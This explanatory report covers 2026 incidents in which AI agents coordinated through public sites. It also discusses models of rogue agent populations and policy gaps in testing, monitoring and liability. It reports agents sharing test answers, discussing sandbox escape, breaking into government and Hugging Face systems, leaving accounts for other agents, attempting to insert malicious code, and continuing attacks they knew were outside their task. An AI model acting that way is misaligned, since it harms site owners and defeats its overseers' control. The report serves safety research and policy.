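Agents can also leave notes where anyone can read them. In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by Sydney Von Arx and colleagues, described about 18,000 posts by agents on a small wiki run by German volunteers. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and shared answers to tests that required looking up information on the web. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that they used 3,700 names over six weeks. Von Arx and colleagues think these agents were probably separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face.

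Other researchers quickly found more sites. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported more than 10 previously undisclosed sites and said the activity did not amount to hacking. In Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), a volunteer group said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. One member had searched for odd names and phrases that agents reused. This method is good at finding agents that share a model but would be less likely to find a group whose members wrote differently.

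Some of the agents were gathering information in ways that website owners had not agreed to:

- Fortune (2026) reports that agents reused access codes that people had accidentally published, and drew data from an FBI site for crime statistics. The data were meant to be public anyway.
- A researcher linked 16,000 scans of a United Nations statistics portal to OpenAI's agents, according to Riley (2026), in *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents*.
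- Deutscher (2026), in *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm*, describes agents that had to answer questions about Australia. When public sources did not have the answers, they broke into a government health statistics site and downloaded unpublished figures, though no patient data.
- Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, found aggressive probing of many government sites, including two failed hacking attempts. They found no case in which agents obtained information that was not already public.

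These cases are close to the report's central concern because each agent needed only an answer to a question, but their combined visits to the sites looked like organised reconnaissance. The number of visits does not show how many agents were in contact, since agents with similar tasks will visit the same sites without being in contact. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a list of cases from a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, includes models from three other developers that tried to register with the EPA, the US environmental regulator, or to get past checks that block bots. They did so during benchmark tests, and most likely behaved similarly because the tests required similar information.

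The agents on the German wiki appear to have had one developer and one kind of task, so this case also does not fully count as separate deployment. However, an agent with a different owner could have read the same answers on the wiki and added its own.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

Agents also came into contact through a public site in a much smaller test with a different developer's model. In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

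One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and other material, with instructions for using them. Later agents found and used these, so each could start from what an earlier one had left without needing to converse with it. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had not expected them to use it to target real people.

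This case shows that agents can pool their work if they have a public place to leave material and a reason to look there, even without a shared internal service or tens of thousands of agents running at once. AISI does not say how much the shared material helped, and most of the 19 actions came from one agent's persistent attempts. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, which failed because a person reviewed the code and rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

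These agents also shared one operator and worked on one challenge, and AISI had turned off the developers' filters against hacking. Mythos 5 was among the strongest models available, so the case provides little evidence about weak agents.

### The dispute over what the incidents mean

Anderson takes the incidents as evidence that safety does not carry over from individual agents to groups. Even if each agent accepts human correction, a group of them may not. The behaviour of some of OpenAI's agents supports his view. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but continued on the grounds that others were already taking part. Anderson acknowledges that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those that found it may therefore have been easier to persuade than a typical agent, and the incident does not show how a random selection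 of agents would have behaved.

The agents also sometimes restrained one another. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the others for consent, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. OpenAI found other agents that read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. But Wijk and colleagues searched their records for agents that had considered alerting people to the attack and found only between three and six, none of which did so.

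Anderson also expects groups that form this way to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with a modest goal seldom needs help. He calls the evidence from OpenAI mixed. Its agents attacked another company, but most did it to pass a test, and they did not go on to pursue anything more ambitious.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, reached a much more alarming conclusion in a personal assessment. She had expected to find a few separately escaped agents, but found over a thousand working on projects that outlasted individual agents. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thought that within another six months, leading agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, which later, stronger models could then help spread.

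Cotra's forecast assumes that the next increase in scale, cooperation and deception will be as large as the last one. A single incident with weakened safeguards is weak evidence for that. OpenAI reports that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during these exercises can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. This figure comes from the company responsible for the incident, and a hundredfold reduction could still leave many cases among millions of agents. Cotra's scenario also concerns agents inside one company, which share a model and often the same computers. Agents that belong to strangers would have less in common and fewer chances to find one another.

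The computer scientist Newport argues in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that people are reading far too much into the agents' written reasoning. He cites studies showing that a model's stated reasoning may have little to do with how it reached its answer. He also suggests that models trained on stories about rebellious AI will produce similar language when a prompt refers to them as AI systems. He first described the "swarm" as a way for one program to split up a long job, but corrected this on 1 September and accepted that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent agents.

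His objection weakens claims about why the agents acted, including the claim that some volunteered out of concern for others. It does much less to weaken the evidence of what they did. Agents sent the messages, used one another's discoveries and entered Hugging Face's servers. Aggregate capability does not depend on motives, so most of the evidence for it would hold even if all the agents' written reasoning were unreliable.

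The agents' reasons matter more for predicting whether other agents would do the same. If OpenAI's agents cooperated because their developer had trained them to work in teams, agents without that training might ignore a note from an unfamiliar agent. Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's tests shows that Anthropic's models can make such contact too. But Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its agents in a similar way, so both cases may have the same cause.

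## Testing and monitoring populations of agents

Cotra's scenario, in which a hidden operation outlasts the individual agents that run it, depends partly on how many agents there are. If escaped agents could take over computers and use them to run more agents, their population would grow or shrink depending on how often they succeeded and how quickly people shut them down. The model that Crawley and Tanaka published in October 2026 implies that a developer who correctly found that a group of 16 agents would die out could be wrong to expect the same of 500.

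### When a population would grow

When the N units in a population collaborate, they make one joint attempt per period to gain computing power, and the attempt succeeds with probability p(N). The population loses a fraction μ of its units each period, and a success adds an average of κ units for every existing one. The population therefore grows only if p(N) exceeds μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit.

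To estimate how p(N) changes with N, they treat the joint attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions. Each extra step of depth multiplies the number of paths to explore, and they assume that it also solves a fixed share of the cases that still fail. If N units do N times as much useful work as one, every doubling of the population lets it search a fixed distance deeper. This gives

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β).

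Here N_ref is the size of a group that someone has tested, p_ref is that group's success rate, and β measures the gain from collaboration. Each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical size:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β).

In the published example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time, p_crit is 20% and β is 0.035. Doubling the group to 32 reduces the chance of failure only from 90% to 87.8%, but with repeated doublings the success rate reaches 20% at a group size of about 463. Populations below that size shrink and larger ones grow, even though the individual agents are the same. Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who showed with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

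Without collaboration, there is no critical size, because doubling the population doubles both the additions and the losses. For example, if 10% of units succeed in adding one unit each period and 20% of units are lost, a population of ten and a population of a thousand both shrink by 10% per period.

This is consistent with the coverage formula, in which more attempts give more successes. The ten units have about a 65% chance of breaking in somewhere, and the thousand are almost certain to. If a single break-in is enough to cause the harm, the larger population is more dangerous even while it is dying out. Whether a population grows depends on the number of successes per unit, which adding more units does not change if they act independently. Separately deployed agents would normally act independently, so the critical size would matter for them only if they found each other and began to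 work together, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

### Why the threshold is so uncertain

Small changes to the example greatly change the critical size. Crawley and Tanaka calculated the first figure in the table and the last three, and the others come from putting different numbers into their formula.

| Change to the example | Critical size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| β is 0.07 instead of 0.035 | 86 |
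| β is 0.0175 instead of 0.035 | about 13,400 |
| The tested group succeeds 12% of the time instead of 10% | 244 |
| p_crit is 25% instead of 20% | about 2,900 |
| Units duplicate some of one another's work | 1,714 |
| A communication bottleneck limits the group's useful work | 550 |
| Congestion makes very large groups less effective | Growth only between 761 and 2,610 |

The most important unknown is β, which nobody has measured for the task of setting up more agents on seized computers. The nearest evidence comes from two tests on which OpenAI reported results for 1, 4 and 16 agents. When Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to a test of exploiting known software flaws, β was between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. In the example, that range alone means the critical size could be anywhere from about 88 to 1,780. For difficult web searches, β was between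 0.11 and 0.33. Each fit uses only three data points, and many other curves would fit them equally well.

Even the success rate of the tested group is hard to measure accurately enough to estimate the critical size. After 225 attempts by groups of 16, the measured rate would typically be off by about two percentage points. The critical size would be about 870 if the true rate were 8%, but 244 if it were 12%.

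The theory also assumes that large populations lose the same share of their units as small ones, but ten thousand rogue agents would probably attract more attention than ten. If losses rose by a quarter, p_crit would go from 20% to 25% and the critical size would be about six times as large. Shutting down unauthorised agents slightly faster could therefore prevent a much larger population from growing. The theory predicts endless growth above the threshold only because it assumes that agents never run short of computers to seize.

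Correlated failure can limit how often even a large group succeeds, but the formula doesn't account for this and implies that a large enough group will almost always succeed. If all the units run the same model and none can get past a certain defence, p(N) may level off below p_crit, so no population would grow. A communication bottleneck can have the same effect. In Crawley and Tanaka's version with a bottleneck, every population shrinks if β is below about 0.026.

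Another problem is that the theory tracks the average outcome, which can differ greatly from the typical one. Suppose each success adds one unit per member and the population loses a fifth of its units every period. A period with a success multiplies the population by 1.8, and a period without one multiplies it by 0.8. At the critical size, the units succeed in one period out of five on average, which keeps the average population steady. But one success and four failures leave a population at 1.8 × 0.8⁴, or 74% of its original size. Most populations shrink, while a few have more successes and grow enough to keep the average up. With these numbers, a typical population would need about 7,800 units to grow. The average and typical outcomes are closer if each attempt changes the population by less.

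The figure of 463 therefore cannot serve as a safety limit, and Crawley and Tanaka do not claim to know whether any current population is near its threshold. Their case for testing larger groups is stronger because it depends only on the assumption that success rises with group size. They point out that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematics problem, but has published results on security-related tasks only for groups of up to 16.

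### Larger tests and slower growth

Crawley and Tanaka propose that developers enlarge their deployments gradually ("population pacing") and measure how well the agents can acquire resources at each size before expanding further ("ecological red teaming"). Earlier multi-agent tests, including one by Microsoft with more than a hundred agents, used a fixed number of agents and did not measure whether that number could grow. Developers would have to repeat the measurements for each new generation of models, because more capable agents have a lower critical size.

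Such tests could give some warning. In the example, a group of 256 would succeed about 18% of the time, so a developer would see the rate climbing towards 20%. But after 100 attempts by groups of that size, or 25,600 agent runs, the developer couldn't reliably tell 18% from 20%. Large tests also carry risks, since the attack on Hugging Face began in one.

A developer alone cannot measure everything in the formula. The loss rate depends on how quickly cloud companies and other outsiders find unauthorised agents, and the gain from a success depends on how many agents the seized computers can run. Estimating either would require information from companies not involved in the test.

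Pacing suits a company that decides how many agents to run, as OpenAI did in July, but nobody decides the total number that customers run. A provider could limit the number of agents per customer, but it can't control rivals' models or models that people have downloaded. If only one provider limited its sales, it would lose customers to the others. If a government required population tests before every expansion, the largest companies could most easily afford them, and smaller competitors might be unable to expand.

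Safety researchers had recommended testing in stages before Crawley and Tanaka. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) advised organisations to increase their exposure to possible harm gradually. That report covered agents within one organisation. The Australian government then commissioned a follow-up, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), on agents that belong to different organisations.

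The follow-up describes a "joint evaluation gap", in which no organisation can test the whole system because none can inspect other organisations' agents or copy them into its own laboratory. An organisation can build imitations, but its results then depend on its guesses about how the real agents work. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend shared test environments where several organisations enter their agents together, and they report that several projects to build such environments have begun.

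In 2025, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that no framework required or enabled AI companies to test their agents together. It suggested neutral test sites, which safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could help coordinate. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to hesitate because their agents are commercially sensitive, and think governments could help bring the companies together.

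A shared environment could come closer to the strict case than any experiment so far if it included agents with different owners and unrelated goals. Organisers would have to check whether each agent behaved well and also examine what could be learned from all the agents' results combined, which requires some idea of which combinations would be dangerous. The test's findings would go out of date as people deployed new agents.

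### Sharing reports of misuse

A user who splits a harmful job among different companies' models may look harmless to each company. The companies could sometimes detect the job by comparing what they had noticed. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of sharing across organisations, but observe that knowledge of incidents usually stays inside the organisation that discovers them. Hammond and colleagues suggest this is because companies can make money from tools that help agents communicate, which make the agents more useful, but may invest too little in tools for reporting incidents. The researchers think this could justify government support.

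Providers can share only what they have noticed, so if every part of a job looks harmless, they have no suspicious case to report. They could share weaker signs of misuse, but this would affect many innocent customers. Suppose several providers have 10 million customers between them, and 1,000 of these are taking part in a harmful job. A program that catches 90% of the participants and wrongly flags one innocent customer in a thousand would produce 900 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones. If the providers exchanged all the flagged records, the emails, documents and questions of about 10,000 innocent people could end up with companies those people had never dealt with.

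Providers could instead exchange descriptions of a method without naming any customers. This would help each provider recognise the method in its own records, but it would not show that three accounts at three companies belonged to the same person. Providers would need rules on who could join. If only the largest companies took part, they would learn about threats that smaller rivals could not see, and might also learn a good deal about one another's business.

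In the strict case, even perfect sharing of misuse reports might not help. The several hundred firms that each catalogue the machines in their own industry have not misused anything, so there is no misuse to report. Their providers could discover what the firms had collected between them only by combining records of legitimate work, which would create the dangerous compilation.

### Identifiers for agents

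If a thousand agents visit a website in an hour, an identifier that links each agent to its operator could show whether they belong to one person or a thousand. Guessing this from the number of accounts is unreliable. On Moltbook, according to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners of more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents per person. Identifiers would also make it harder for one operator to pose as many, and would help a website's owner find out whom to contact about a misbehaving agent.

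The technical standards for such identifiers already exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues them. A company can issue identifiers for agents on its own platform, but has little reason to do so for agents that people run on their own computers. Reid and colleagues compare the situation with website security before Let's Encrypt, a service whose free, automatic certificates helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. They suggest that a standards body with government funding could do the same for agents. That body would also need a way to cancel identifiers, because current decentralised systems rely on credentials that expire quickly, which does not suit agents that run for months.

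Participation would be voluntary, so an attacker could leave the identifier out. Websites could refuse agents without one, but this would also shut out hobbyists, small companies and anyone else whose agents had no recognised issuer. Hammond and colleagues recommend minimum standards for compatibility, so that users do not become locked into one company's system. An identifier that stayed the same from site to site would also reduce privacy, because websites could combine their records of what a person's agents had read and bought. Operators could use a different identifier for each site, but then nobody could connect visits to several sites without the issuer's help.

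Identifiers would help investigators distinguish the strict case from one operator with many agents, but would not help them detect the harm. If a thousand people's agents together mapped a country's networks, an investigator with accurate identifiers would find a thousand separate operators and, correctly, no common controller.

### Monitoring by network operators

Network operators and hosting companies are well placed to notice scanning and repeated login attempts by separately deployed agents, because they carry traffic from agents regardless of who made the underlying models. They can also raise an alarm based on the total volume of activity without first finding a suspicious source, as Berkeley did with its site-wide count of failed logins.

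Network operators and website owners can easily miss agents gathering public information. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a network operator generally sees which site an agent contacts but not what it reads there. Each site's owner sees only that site's visitors, and an agent that takes one fact from each of ten sites looks like an ordinary reader at all of them. A company that serves a large share of the web could see more of an agent's activity across sites, but relying on such companies would give a few of them an even broader view of what people and their agents do online.

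Reid and colleagues describe a "population-scale monitoring gap", in which an organisation can see everything its own agents do but not the wider pattern they are part of. When agents use a common marketplace, its operator can combine data from all of them. The open internet has no such operator, and methods for combining partial data from volunteers are at an early stage. Hammond and colleagues warn that monitoring agents also means monitoring the people they work for, and call for better techniques to protect privacy.

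One proposed method maps which agents influence which, then looks for groups with unusual combined abilities. It could have identified OpenAI's agents as they gathered on their message board. But agents that never interact would appear on the map as separate points, however much they had collected between them. Detecting them would require comparing what they produce or where they go, which intrudes further on their operators' privacy.

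### Who is responsible for the total

Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. When one organisation runs all the agents, it can control them and answer for them. When several organisations join a marketplace or similar system, they can agree on rules and keep compatible records. In an open environment, agents interact under no common authority, and rules apply only to operators who accept them. Some harms in open environments result from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive, so no single agent is to blame. The Australian report identifies this as a gap but deliberately leaves the response to lawyers and regulators.

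Legal liability often requires that someone failed to take reasonable care. Hammond and colleagues note that courts have said little about what users and developers should expect AI agents to do, so it may be unclear who is liable even when only one agent is involved. When several parties are at fault, a doctrine called joint and several liability can let the victim recover the full amount from any of them. The doctrine would not help if a thousand operators each sent a sensible number of requests to a hospital's website and together put it out of action, because none of them was careless. If an attacker used information that other people's agents had gathered, the attacker would be responsible for the attack, but the victim might have no claim against the people who had unknowingly supplied the information.

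Providers of the most advanced models can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code commits each provider to assessing the risks "stemming from the model". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these must always include the risk of cyber attacks.

Some provisions of the European Commission's code could support population-scale testing. Providers assess their models repeatedly after release, and a change in user access is one suggested trigger for a new assessment, so a provider could schedule tests as its number of customers grew. Providers also gather outside information, for example about other companies' models and past incidents, but each still assesses the risk from its own models. A statement of principles in the code includes information-sharing agreements as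 a possible part of cooperation, but it sets no procedure for sharing.

California's law SB 53 is a poor fit for harm spread over many agents. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it leaves out many of the models that weak agents might use. The law's text, as recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model". If a thousand unconnected agents each caused $2 million in damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come close to the threshold. The legislature acknowledged that less advanced models might also pose catastrophic risks in future, and that it might then need to pass another law.

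SB 53 also excludes risks from information a model provides if it is publicly accessible elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". It is unclear how this would apply to a compilation of public pieces that nobody has published together.

The law does send reports from many companies to one office, California's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report critical safety incidents involving their own models within 15 days, and members of the public can report incidents too. From January 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary without names. It could notice related events reported by several companies. But three of the four kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm to have already happened, and the fourth involves a model that deceives its own developer, so a harmful job divided into harmless-looking parts would not qualify until it had done very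 serious damage.

Someone would also need the authority to act on a warning. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast, and Reid and colleagues would like something similar for agents that spread a failure across many platforms. No single company can stop all of these agents, and no standards body has brought the companies together to arrange a joint shutdown. It is also unclear what legal protection a company would have if it shut down thousands of customers' agents to prevent a harm that none of those customers would have caused alone.
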